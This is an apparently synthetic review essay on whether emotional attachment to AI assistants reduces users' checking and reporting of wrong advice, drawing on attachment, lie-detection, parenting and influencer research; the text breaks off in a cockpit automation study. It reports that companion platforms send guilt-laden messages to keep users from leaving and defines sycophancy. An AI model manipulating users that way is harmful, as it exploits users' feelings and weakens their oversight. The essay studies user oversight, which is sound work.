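# Attachment to AI assistants and users' scrutiny of their advice

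## How users oversee AI advice, and how attachment could interfere

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. Some of their answers are wrong, and often only the person who asked is in a position to notice. Some people also become attached to the assistant they use. They confide in it, keep it open while they work, and grieve when its maker changes it. Psychologists and AI safety researchers want to know whether people who feel close to an assistant question its claims and recommendations less.

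How attachment affects users' scrutiny matters because much of the supervision of AI assistants falls to people who never agreed to do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when something goes wrong. In their account, an organisation has to appoint people to this role and train them for it. Nobody appoints or trains a person who asks a chatbot about a tax form. User oversight is the part of AI oversight that ordinary users like this person do when they notice a problem in an answer, check it, reject it and report it.

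### From noticing an error to reporting it

Suppose an assistant gives a user the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller. Five things must happen for her to avoid harm and for somebody who can fix the error to learn of it. She must notice that the figure is odd and doubt the assistant rather than her own memory. She must then verify the answer, which means checking it against another source, such as the leaflet in the box, before accepting it. Finally, she must reject the advice and report it through a thumbs-down button, a complaint to the company or a letter to a regulator.

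People skip steps, and a user can reject an answer on a hunch. Still, losses multiply from one step to the next. As a made-up example, if users complete each of five steps 80% of the time, they report about 33 of every 100 errors. If the rate for just one step drops to 60%, they report about 25. A modest change in one habit could therefore matter to a company that relies on complaints to find errors.

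Noticing errors is hard even for people who know that their job is to review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed the work of computer-use agents, programs that operate a computer on a person's behalf. Excluding runs that hit a time limit or a technical fault, person and agent together got one of nine attempts wrong on the first task, five of ten on the second and ten of twelve on the third. Participants missed small errors that had large effects, though what counted as an error was partly a matter of judgement.

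In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a study of everyday chatbot use, 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content, 51.6% numbers, 47.7% work-related output and 36.6% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify. People probably check less than they report, and even on these figures about a third do not always check facts. Most of those who described the chatbot's role called it a tool, an assistant or a time-saver, so the results are weak evidence about users who are attached to a chatbot.

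Users are the first to depend on their own scrutiny of AI advice, along with anyone who acts on what they pass on. Developers depend on it too. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a rapidly growing interest among researchers and companies in having end users audit AI products, and presents a platform for such audits, which its designers planned after a study with 11 users and seven industry practitioners. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the correction of single outputs from two broader kinds of oversight. In "systemic" oversight, developers watch a system over many cases and redesign or retrain it. In "compliance" oversight, a hospital's compliance officer, for instance, uses patient reports to order retraining. Developers have other ways to find errors, such as their own tests, but when they rely on complaints, they miss the errors that users accept.

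### Attachment, warmth and their neighbours

Attachment here means a user's lasting emotional bond with an assistant, shown for instance by distress at losing it or by turning to it for comfort. Warmth is a friendly, caring manner in the assistant's replies. A company can make its assistant warmer overnight, but attachment takes longer to form, and some users will enjoy a warm manner for years without caring which assistant they use.

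*Designing Ethical Social Robots* reports a field study in which older adults met a social robot repeatedly. The robot behaved emotively with some participants, but this had no significant effect on attachment overall. Attachment stayed low to medium for most participants and did not grow with exposure. Two people became highly attached and remained so, and both had met the emotive robot. The study had too few participants to rule out that the robot's emotive behavior contributed to their attachment.

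Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to a machine, or designing a machine to invite this. It need not lead to attachment, since a user who suspects a chatbot of having intentions may dislike it more. Relationship-seeking AI is a model whose behaviour invites a social or emotional bond, for example by disclosing feelings or showing personal interest, whether or not the user forms one. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A warm assistant need not be sycophantic, since it can kindly tell a user that she is wrong.

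A parasocial relationship is a personal relationship that someone feels they have with a person, such as a broadcaster or influencer, who does not know about it or return it. The concept only partly fits chatbots. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) points out that researchers developed the theory and its questionnaires for passive media, where the audience watches and the star never answers. Chatbots do answer, but the comparison still fits in one respect, because *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond with an AI as one-way and non-reciprocal.

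Confusing these terms leads to wrong conclusions about oversight. Suppose people chat for ten minutes with an unfamiliar assistant that is either friendly or curt, and they miss more of the friendly one's errors. That would be an effect of warmth, which might come from more persuasive wording, because ten minutes is too short to form a bond. A survey in which attached users report more trust does concern a bond, but the trust may have come before the attachment.

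### Whether the bonds are attachment at all

Psychologists disagree about whether "attachment" is the right word for users' bonds with AI assistants. In attachment theory, which John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth based on the bond between infants and caregivers, attachment has four markers. A person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, suffers when separated from it, turns to it in distress (a "safe haven"), and feels secure enough because of it to go out and explore (a "secure base").

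De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of AI companions (apps built for ongoing emotional relationships) display all four features of attachment. As evidence of closeness, he cites interviews with 14 users of the companion app Replika, who talked to it daily, and a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users who answered similar questions ranked their assistant below every human relationship, so findings about companions may not apply to general assistants.

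De Freitas has stronger evidence on separation. After Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' posts on Reddit showed more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health than posts about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. In another survey, Replika users expected that losing the companion would disappoint them about as much as losing other favourite products. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and only the loss of a pet would make them mourn more. Consumer annoyance doesn't easily explain that pattern. As evidence for the safe haven, he cites experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness, and a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% of whom used companions for emotional or mental health support. He calls the evidence for the secure base the most tentative of the four.

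By contrast, a critical review by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo concluded that 12 original studies of robots and chatbots do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, as strictly defined in psychology (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). The team thinks people do form personally meaningful connections, but that their involvement varies widely and researchers often describe companionship or anthropomorphism as attachment. The review has weaknesses. It does not claim to be exhaustive, two of its 12 studies were preprints, and the team had to verify its sources again because the records of the original literature search had not survived. Its finding that nobody has yet shown attachment also does not establish that there is none.

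Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, use Ainsworth's criteria to identify attachment to robots and artificial agents in general. For Ainsworth, an affectional bond persists, matters emotionally, and concerns one particular figure whom no other can replace. The person wants contact with that figure and is distressed by involuntary separation. The bond is an attachment only if the person also seeks security and comfort from the figure and uses it as a base from which to explore. Liking a machine, trusting it or spending hours with it does not by itself meet any of these criteria. Khan and Blagrove want researchers to observe what people do under stress, and to offer them a matched alternative partner and see which one they choose.

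The two camps disagree more about the standard of proof than about the facts. De Freitas reasons from resemblance, since daily habits look like staying close and grief after an update looks like separation distress. His critics treat the two security functions as decisive, and he has less evidence for those. If people feel less lonely after a chat, that shows the chat comforted them, but not that they seek out that particular companion when they are frightened or ill.

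*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that the psychologists Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed over five studies with 1,259 people. The scale measures emotional closeness, the replacement of human contact, and "normative regard", meaning respectful or moral consideration for the AI. It can rank users by how strongly they feel, but Khan and Blagrove say self-reports leave open whether those feelings function as attachment.

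For user oversight, the looser definition of attachment is more useful, because a tie that fails Ainsworth's test might still make a person less inclined to check an answer. Whether a tie meets the strict definition still matters for predicting when users will miss mistakes. Khan and Blagrove note that Bowlby's triggers for seeking out an attachment figure include fatigue, illness and pain. If an assistant really serves as a safe haven, its users will rely on it most when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

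### Measuring scrutiny

Reliance means acting on an assistant's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, which experimenters documented well before chatbots, is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the system's reliability. Someone has poorly calibrated trust if they trust an assistant equally on capital cities and local tax law when it is good at the first and bad at the second.

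Users may over-rely on AI advice because they can't tell good advice from bad, or because they accept nearly all of it even though they can tell fairly well. The first cause concerns discrimination, which is how well a user tells right advice from wrong. The second concerns readiness to accept, which is how easily a user says yes to advice of any quality. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed separating the two with signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions under uncertainty. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built a model of advice-taking on this proposal.

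Let H be the share of right advice that a user accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that the same user accepts. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Then:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- readiness to accept: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A user who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting advice, and the lower c is, the stronger that leaning is.

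Two hypothetical users each receive 100 pieces of advice, 20 of them wrong. User A accepts 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. User B, who is attached to the assistant, accepts 95% of the right advice and 67% of the wrong advice.

| | User A | User B (bonded) |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 20 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 82 | 82.6 |
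| Discrimination, d′ | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Readiness to accept, c | −0.64 | −1.04 |

For A, d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and c is −1.28/2 = −0.64. For B, the two z-values are 1.64 and 0.44, so d′ is 1.20 and c is −1.04. B does slightly better on the usual measure, the number of correct decisions. But B catches 6.6 errors where A catches 10, a third fewer, and nearly all of that loss comes from B's greater readiness to accept advice. If B had differed from A only in readiness to accept, B would still have caught only about 6.9.

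Average accuracy hides this because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice here. B accepts more answers than A, and most of the extra ones are right, which offsets the additional errors B lets through. This result depends on treating a wrongly accepted answer as no worse than a wrongly rejected one. Once it is about 1.2 times as bad, A comes out ahead. The result also depends on the assistant staying as accurate as it is. If 40 of the 100 answers were wrong and neither user changed habits, A would decide correctly 74 times and B about 70. User B is therefore the weaker safeguard when the assistant has got worse and nobody has said so, which is when a safeguard is needed.

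A similar effect appeared in a laboratory experiment that did not involve attachment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor discrimination differed significantly between the groups. Yet people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present. Their c was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. Knowledge of the task improved discrimination but did not change the threshold. The match with users A and B is loose, because a "yes" meant "the theme is present" and not "I accept the advice", but the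 experiment shows that equal scores can hide a shift in the standard of evidence.

People do not always accept AI advice as readily as User B, however. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks that ranged from identifying skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's own judgement, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They were therefore more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But these people already had an opinion of their own, whereas a person who asks a chatbot a question often has none.

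### Routes from attachment to weaker scrutiny

Before today's chatbots, *Designing Ethical Social Robots* had already named over-trusting the robot and relying on it too much as risks for its two highly attached participants, though the study did not test whether either happened.

People tend to presume that what others say is true, which psychologists call truth bias. Users who treat an AI assistant as a friend may extend this presumption to it. They then don't doubt an odd-looking answer when they should, or they assume that they have misunderstood it.

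Users might also trust an assistant because they like it, without evidence that it is reliable. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* argues that the back-and-forth of dialogue with conversational AI prompts social reactions, so users can become attached before they have weighed the system's reliability, rather than afterwards as one would expect. It argues that this attachment then makes them more trusting and more willing to follow recommendations. Both this effect and the presumption of honesty would show up mainly as users accepting advice more readily.

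If attachment leads a user to stop consulting a second source, the user loses the information that separates right answers from wrong ones and should become worse at telling them apart (lower discrimination). Checking can feel like an accusation between friends, and a user may feel the same way about checking an assistant. *Verification Without Distrust* proposes treating verification as a routine that implies no distrust, which might make checking easier for someone who is fond of the assistant.

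Reluctance to confront or report is the route that d′ and c would miss entirely, since a user can privately disbelieve an answer and still say nothing. De Freitas supplies a possible mechanism. Companions that express needs and hurt feelings draw on people's urge to give care as well as their wish to receive it, and users may come to feel responsible for the AI. An audit found that all five companion platforms it examined used emotionally manipulative messages, such as guilt appeals, when a user tried to leave. In a test on the general population, these tactics kept people talking longer. That work did not measure whether users also held back corrections or complaints, but a user who feels guilty about saying goodbye might plausibly feel guilty about pressing a button marked "bad response" too. An attached user might also fear that complaints will lead the company to change the assistant.

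All four routes have an alternative explanation that doesn't involve emotion. People may accept an assistant's answers because it has usually been right, and skip the check because checking takes time. Someone whose assistant has worked well for a year has good reason to trust it and has probably grown fond of it too, so attachment and acceptance would occur together without either causing the other. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which the bond with chatbots rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection, which fits this explanation fairly well. So does Benk and Miller's experiment, in which a recommendation on a screen was enough to lower people's standard of evidence.

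The two explanations lead to different predictions once the assistant starts to fail. If users accept its advice only because it seems competent and convenient, attached and unattached users with the same experience of it should grow wary at the same rate as visible errors accumulate. If attachment itself has an effect, attached users should keep accepting its advice for longer.

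## Bonds between people: partners, parents and influencers

Long before people could become attached to chatbots, psychologists and communication researchers asked whether people scrutinise those close to them less than they scrutinise strangers. They studied couples who lie to each other, children whose mothers call things by the wrong names, and followers of influencers who are paid to recommend products. The couples and children had real bonds, unlike the participants in most experiments with AI advisers. Some of the influencer research studied established followers, while some studied people who had only just seen a stranger's photograph.

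### Partners and lies

In 1986 the communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed a model of why people might miss the lies of someone they love. As a relationship deepens, each partner becomes more confident that they can tell when the other is lying. That confidence strengthens truth bias, the tendency to presume honesty, so they become less accurate at detecting lies. In this model, the cause is the feeling of knowing a partner well, rather than affection itself. A user might feel they know an assistant well after a year of daily use.

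In 1997, Swann and Gill offered an explanation for the first step, from closeness to confidence. They studied couples who differed in how long they had dated and how involved they were. In their account, people build up a rich picture of a partner, and its richness makes them confident even about things the details have no bearing on, without making them more accurate about those things. Someone who learns that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may feel surer that the partner has had few lovers, because all three seem to express "morality".

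Closeness can also bring knowledge that helps people detect lies. Comadena, in *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, found that intimates were generally better than friends at detecting lies about both facts and feelings. This is evidence against the model but does not refute it, because friends also have a bond, and the comparison does not show what happens to one couple as it grows closer.

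The second step, from confidence to truth bias, is hard to isolate because people presume honesty in almost everyone. According to the National Communication Association, people in lie-detection studies are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Police officers do no better than students. People believe others more often than not, whether or not they are being told the truth, so closeness could only add to a bias that already applies to strangers.

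Partners may presume honesty because it helps their relationship, and not only because they are confident in each other. In a laboratory study that the University of Rochester describes, romantic partners told each other about a change they wanted to see in the other. Le et al. (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, report that more expressed and perceived honesty was associated with better relationships, whether or not the partners' views of that honesty matched. If partners benefit from thinking each other honest even when they are mistaken, they have little reason to check.

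The third step, from truth bias to lower accuracy, needed a correction. McCornack and his research assistant Timothy Levine first asked whether suspicion could protect people from their partners' lies. *When lovers become leery* (1990), their study of 107 unmarried couples, distinguished suspicion aroused by a situation from a general tendency to be suspicious. Both affected accuracy, and under certain conditions situational suspicion made people substantially better at detecting a partner's deception. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) recalls that a warning about possible lies weakened truth bias but did not remove it. He and another colleague replicated that finding in 2011.

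Levine's understanding of the 1990 results changed about a decade later, when his colleague Hee Sun Park came up with the "veracity effect". People judge true statements more accurately than lies, simply because they believe most of what they hear. Suspicion makes them better at catching lies and worse at recognising truths, and across the two the gains and losses cancel. Invented figures for a trusting and a wary partner show how this works:

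| | Trusting partner | Wary partner |
|---|---|---|
| True statements believed | 75% | 65% |
| Lies caught | 35% | 45% |
| Overall accuracy if half of all statements are lies | 55% | 55% |
| Overall accuracy if one statement in ten is a lie | 71% | 63% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Readiness to accept, c | −0.53 | −0.26 |

Wariness hardly changes how well a partner tells truth from lies. It only makes them slower to believe. So if closeness strengthens truth bias, it reliably lowers the share of lies people catch, while its effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the partner lies. Levine therefore considers trust highly advantageous where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, which he thinks describes most human communication. A user whose assistant is usually right is in much the same position.

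Some psychologists think suspicion makes people worse at detecting lies. In two experiments that Marielle Stel and colleagues published in 2020, participants whom the researchers had made distrustful judged honest people to be more deceitful than liars. The researchers proposed that distrustful people rely on false beliefs about how liars behave, such as that they avoid eye contact. Levine doubts this because averted eyes carry almost no information either way, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it. People usually distinguish lies from truth about 0.4 standard deviations better than chance, whereas Stel's distrustful participants did 0.89 and 2.09 standard deviations worse than chance. Levine is defending his own theory, but hundreds of earlier results support him.

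His truth-default theory also affects how researchers should test scrutiny. He argues that the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to people unless something triggers it. Psychologists often have a research assistant pose as a participant, and the real participants almost never suspect. Their accuracy is near zero, compared with 54% in studies where an experimenter asks people to look for lies. Asking is itself a trigger, so an experiment that asks people to judge whether a chatbot's answer is correct may make them more careful than they would be at home, and so understate how many errors they miss. If closeness mainly keeps doubt from arising, such an experiment could miss its effect altogether.

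Once people doubt what they have been told, evidence helps them judge it. Levine thinks people outside the laboratory catch lies by checking facts, drawing on what they already know, and considering whether the story is plausible and what motive the speaker has. They do much better this way than by watching the speaker's face and manner. This is fairly good news for supervising text-based assistants, which have no face to watch, as long as users do check.

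ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) disagree with Levine about what happens before doubt becomes conscious. He thinks the unconscious mind simply believes. They hold that people register lies in bodily and other nonconscious reactions, and that the information reaches conscious judgement when the cost of missing a lie exceeds the cost of showing distrust. With a partner, showing distrust is expensive, because a false accusation can damage the relationship. On this account a close partner half-knows and does not let herself find out. The two theories suggest different remedies. If Levine is right, people need a trigger and something to check against. If ten Brinke and colleagues are right, it would also help to make doubt cheaper to express.

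### Children whose mothers misname things

Because partners choose each other, people who trust easily may end up in closer relationships. Infants have no such choice of mother, and psychologists can measure the bond years before they test what the child believes. *Young children's trust in their mother's claims* (2009) reports a longitudinal study in which Corriveau, Harris and colleagues did this with 147 children.

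At 15 months, each child went through the Strange Situation, Ainsworth's procedure for observing how an infant behaves when the mother leaves and comes back. The researchers classified 96 children as secure (using the mother as a base for exploring), 26 as avoidant (playing independently and keeping away from her), 9 as resistant (staying close to her, monitoring her and exploring little) and 16 as disorganised (showing confused behaviour, such as freezing in her presence).

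The children took the tests at ages four and five. Each child sat across a table from their mother and an unfamiliar woman. An interviewer showed the child an object and asked which of the two women they would like to ask about it. Both women then gave contradictory answers. The interviewer repeated the answers and asked the child which was right.

At age four, the children saw objects such as a toilet flapper, which the mother might call a "yiff" and the stranger a "zazz", so they could choose between the names only by who was speaking. At five, they saw computer-made pictures of hybrid animals. Some were an even mix, such as half cow and half horse, so either name would do. Others were mostly one animal, such as a creature that was three-quarters bird and one-quarter fish. For these, the mother always gave the worse name ("fish") and the stranger the better one ("bird").

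The figures below show how often children chose their mother, combining the choice of whom to ask with the choice of whom to believe.

| Attachment in infancy | Unfamiliar objects | Even hybrids | Hybrids that contradict the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidant (26 children) | 58% | 47% | 34% |
| Secure (96) | 67% | 64% | 44% |
| Resistant (9) | 74% | 72% | 58% |
| Disorganised (16) | 63% | 52% | 52% |

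Children as a whole preferred their mother when nothing they could see favoured either woman, which was reasonable because they had no better evidence. They turned to her less when what they saw contradicted her. Secure children favoured their mother in the first two tasks and the stranger in the third, each time more often than chance. Avoidant children never clearly favoured their mother, and they rejected what she said when it contradicted the picture. Resistant children favoured their mother in the first two tasks but showed no clear preference in the third.

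Corriveau and colleagues describe the secure children as flexible, relying on their mother or on what they saw as the situation required. The comparison between groups supports a slightly weaker claim. The groups differed in how much they relied on their mother overall, but the statistical analysis found no sign that they differed in how strongly they reacted to contrary evidence. When deciding whom to believe, secure children accepted their mother's name 63% of the time for even hybrids and 40% for lopsided ones, while resistant children went from 81% to 53%. Resistant children's acceptance fell at least as much, but from a higher starting level, so they still accepted about half of their mother's wrong names. In signal detection terms, the groups clearly differed in how readily they accepted what their mother told them, but it remains open whether they also differed in discrimination.

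Nine children are too few to settle that. Given how much they varied, the true average for resistant children in the third task could plausibly lie between about 40% and 76%. Attachment in infancy is also correlated with other traits of mother and child. The result held when the researchers controlled for social class and vocabulary, but they did not measure temperament or self-confidence and could not fully rule out that some mothers spoke more convincingly than others.

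Even so, the study counts against a simple rule that the more attached people are, the less they question. Psychologists in Ainsworth's tradition regard all four groups as attached to their mothers, including the avoidant children, who keep their distance. The study therefore had no unattached children to compare, and the differences in the table were between kinds of attachment. A secure child has someone to rely on, which may make it easier to trust what she sees, while a resistant child looks to her mother to find out what to think.

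How much children favoured their mother when judging unfamiliar objects at four did not significantly predict how much they favoured her against visible evidence at five, in any of the groups. Relying on someone when there is no other evidence and believing her against the evidence therefore seem to be separate habits. A survey finding that attached users ask their assistant more often would not show that they believe it over a contrary source.

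If bonds with AI assistants vary in a similar way, a questionnaire that measures only how strongly users feel would group together two kinds of users. Some enjoy the assistant and consult it first but drop its answer when a product's leaflet contradicts it, while others cannot decide anything without it. Averaging over both groups could hide a real effect in the second.

*The Role of Caregiver Attachment in Vicarious Fear Learning in Children* (Reynolds, 2025) reports experiments in which children learned to fear an animal by watching someone else react to it. When children watched their mother, the quality of attachment did not significantly affect how frightening they believed the animal to be, but those who trusted her less avoided it more. This difference between belief and behaviour is a reason to measure both in users of AI.

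### Influencers and advertising labels

Followers' bonds with influencers are one-sided, as are users' bonds with AI assistants. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction, an audience's illusion of contact with a performer who cannot respond to them individually. In *Beyond likes*, Breves, Liebers and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from a parasocial relationship, which continues after the video ends, as when a follower thinks about an influencer before going to sleep. Such a relationship starts with a first impression and reaches commitment only after many good encounters.

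Influencers make their living largely from advertising, and in many places they must label it by law. Researchers can therefore study whether such a warning still works on people who are fond of the source. Three ideas from the psychology of persuasion suggest how it might fail.

Persuasion knowledge, a concept from a 1994 model by Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, is what people know about attempts to persuade them and how they respond. Breves and colleagues divide it into two parts. The conceptual part is recognising that a post is an advertisement and understanding what it is for. The evaluative part is whether a person is sceptical of the advertisement, likes it and finds it appropriate. A label supplies the conceptual part, but followers make the evaluation themselves.

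Counterarguing means thinking of objections to a message while hearing or reading it. Someone who hears a car salesman praise a car wonders about the mileage. The same praise from a friend may not prompt such questions, because the listener sees no motive to mislead or does not enjoy finding fault with a friend.

According to dual-process theories of persuasion, which Shelly Chaiken and, separately, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people weigh a speaker's arguments when they have both the motivation and the ability. Otherwise they rely on easier signals, such as whether they like the speaker. These theories therefore predict that liking will sway people most when the matter seems unimportant, when they are tired, or when they don't know enough to judge the arguments. People often consult AI assistants about subjects they know too little about to judge the answers.

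The evidence suggests that people can recognise an advertisement without becoming more sceptical of it. In a 2021 study that Breves and colleagues summarise, a parasocial relationship with an influencer made no significant difference to whether people recognised advertising, but it did make them judge the advertising more favourably. Breves and colleagues' explanation is that followers have formed a stable view of the influencer as trustworthy over weeks, months or years. When a sponsored post appears, they assume a good motive, for example that she promotes the product because she uses it and likes it. Laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are AI could likewise fail to make attached users more sceptical, since these users generally know that already.

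Advertising labels on influencers' posts have little effect to begin with, so a bond with the influencer has little effect to weaken. In *Hope You're Not Totally Commercial!* (2022), people responded less favourably to a post when they recognised it as advertising, because they found the influencer less credible and thought worse of such endorsements. The overall effect was weak and varied with the strength of the parasocial relationship and with people's general scepticism about influencer marketing. Naderer, Matthes and Schäfer (2021), in *Effects of disclosing ads on Instagram*, likewise cite only some earlier studies as indicating that disclosure makes attitudes less positive. They tested whether the effect depends on how similar followers feel to the influencer, which is one of several things besides a bond that could weaken it.

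It is also uncertain how much of followers' trust comes from the bond. Most of this research compares followers with non-followers, and Breves and colleagues report that such studies consistently find followers easier to persuade. But people chose for themselves whether to follow an influencer, and a woman who follows a make-up artist probably already liked make-up, and perhaps the same brands. The pattern also has exceptions. In a survey of players of romantic mobile games, romantic feelings towards a character were significantly linked with plans to spend money in the game, but friendly feelings were not.

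Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection, but they may measure first impressions rather than attachment. In one, women looked at pictures of an attractive or an unattractive live streamer and imagined the streamer advertising a beauty product. Those who saw the attractive streamer reported stronger romantic feelings and more interest in buying the product. Breves and colleagues object that the streamers were fictional, so participants had no chance to form a relationship with them, and that an attractive person may simply suit a beauty product better. The first objection also applies to experiments in which people meet a friendly chatbot for the first time.

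They tried to do better in their own experiment, with 220 German social media users. They compared followers with non-followers, and influencers whose gender the participant found attractive with influencers whose gender the participant did not. Romantic potential by itself had no significant effect on how participants judged the advertising or whether they intended to buy. It had an indirect effect through emotional love, but none through physical attraction. Physical attraction formed relatively quickly, while emotional affection took longer. The indirect effect is weaker evidence than a direct one would be, because the researchers could not assign people to feel love, and something else may have raised both the affection and the wish to buy. But if the result is right, the feeling that matters for persuasion is emotional affection, which a single laboratory session is less likely to produce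 than physical attraction.

### The view that people are hard to fool

A group of philosophers and cognitive scientists, including Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, think that people are hard to fool and usually have good reason when they trust a familiar source. On this view, closeness is less of a weakness than it has looked so far.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans must have evolved mental mechanisms for assessing both what they hear and who says it. People depend on what others tell them, but others sometimes gain by misleading them. If listeners could not sort good information from bad at least moderately well, they would lose more than they gained by listening, and communication would break down. Sperber and colleagues call this capacity epistemic vigilance and distinguish it from distrust. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where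 pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still keep a loose watch on everyone else, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody staggers.

Sperber and colleagues dispute the idea that people believe first and examine later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had supported it by teaching participants made-up facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then telling them whether each was true or false. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic belief disappeared.

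Young children are vigilant too, noticing at 16 months when someone misuses a familiar word and preferring at three informants who are well-meaning and have been right before. Mercier extends the argument to adults in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), arguing that people have sophisticated mechanisms for evaluating what they hear and reject messages that clash with what they already believe. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes his argument that many advertisements only move people between nearly identical brands of toothpaste or soda, where a small nudge is reason enough to choose. The reviewer accepts this but points out that manipulators can still exploit a habit of responding to small social signals, however sensible the habit is.

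From this standpoint, trust in someone close largely reflects past experience. A partner has told the truth many times, a mother has usually known what things are called, and an influencer has recommended products that followers liked. It would be foolish to trust them no more than a stranger. The mother-and-stranger study can support both this reading and the other one, since most children favoured their mother when they had no other evidence and turned to her less when they had some.

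Sperber and colleagues concede, however, that people often fall back on a general impression that someone is trustworthy, because judging an informant topic by topic takes effort. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning that she has the right information, and benevolent, meaning that she wants to share it. Both vary from topic to topic. In their example, one can trust Joan about Japanese prints, except when she is selling one. People form general impressions of trustworthiness quickly. In one experiment, the judgments of people who saw a face for a tenth of a second had a correlation of 0.73 with those of people who could look as long as they liked.

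The disagreement is therefore about whether people who are close to a source grow wary as fast as others once it starts getting things wrong, as it is for AI assistants. None of the work on couples, children or influencers tests this directly, because none of it follows people while a source they are close to becomes less reliable. Even a vigilant listener also needs some way to check advice, and she can miss errors if she knows nothing about the topic, has no second source and never learns how past advice turned out.

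### What may not carry over to AI

An assistant's track record is a poorer guide to its future advice than a partner's, because a partner changes slowly and their weak spots become familiar. An assistant's maker can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the same name. A year of good recipes is also little evidence that the assistant's tax advice is good. And many users never find out whether its past answers were correct, so they notice fewer errors than it made.

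Concern for reputation helps keep people honest, but it may not work the same way on an assistant. Sperber and colleagues point out that someone who misleads people he meets repeatedly may gain at once and lose by it later. In a reply to a critic, *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) goes further and argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners would catch them if they weren't. When a chatbot gives bad advice, any loss of reputation falls on the company, which has millions of other users and hardly notices one user's distrust. If Sperber's argument applies to companies at all, it depends on many users noticing errors and saying so. If attachment made users less vigilant, the company would lose part of its incentive to keep the assistant accurate.

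A bond is also poor evidence of competence. Feeling close to someone suggests, at most, that he means well. Good intentions matter in the research on couples because that research is about lies, but most of an assistant's mistakes involve no wish to deceive. A user's certainty that her assistant is on her side doesn't tell her whether it knows the maximum dose of a painkiller. The shortcut that Sperber and colleagues describe, from a general impression to trust on every topic, makes it easy to mistake apparent kindness for competence.

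Asking a partner for proof also risks a quarrel, and ten Brinke and colleagues build their theory on that risk. An assistant will not leave, sulk or tell mutual friends, and it stays just as obliging however often a user questions it. In this respect, attached users could be freer than spouses to check what they are told, unless they carry over the manners of a human relationship, as users who feel responsible for a companion's feelings may well do.

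## Advisers that are always wrong: overreliance without a bond

Attachment can weaken only the scrutiny that users would otherwise apply, so to judge how much it could matter, researchers need to know how often people accept wrong advice from a machine they have no feelings for. Psychologists measured this in simulated cockpits in the 1990s and, more recently, in short conversations with chatbots. These experiments did not vary how warm the machine was, and they were too brief for anyone to form a bond with it.

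### Students in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Eighty students flew eight simulated flights each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

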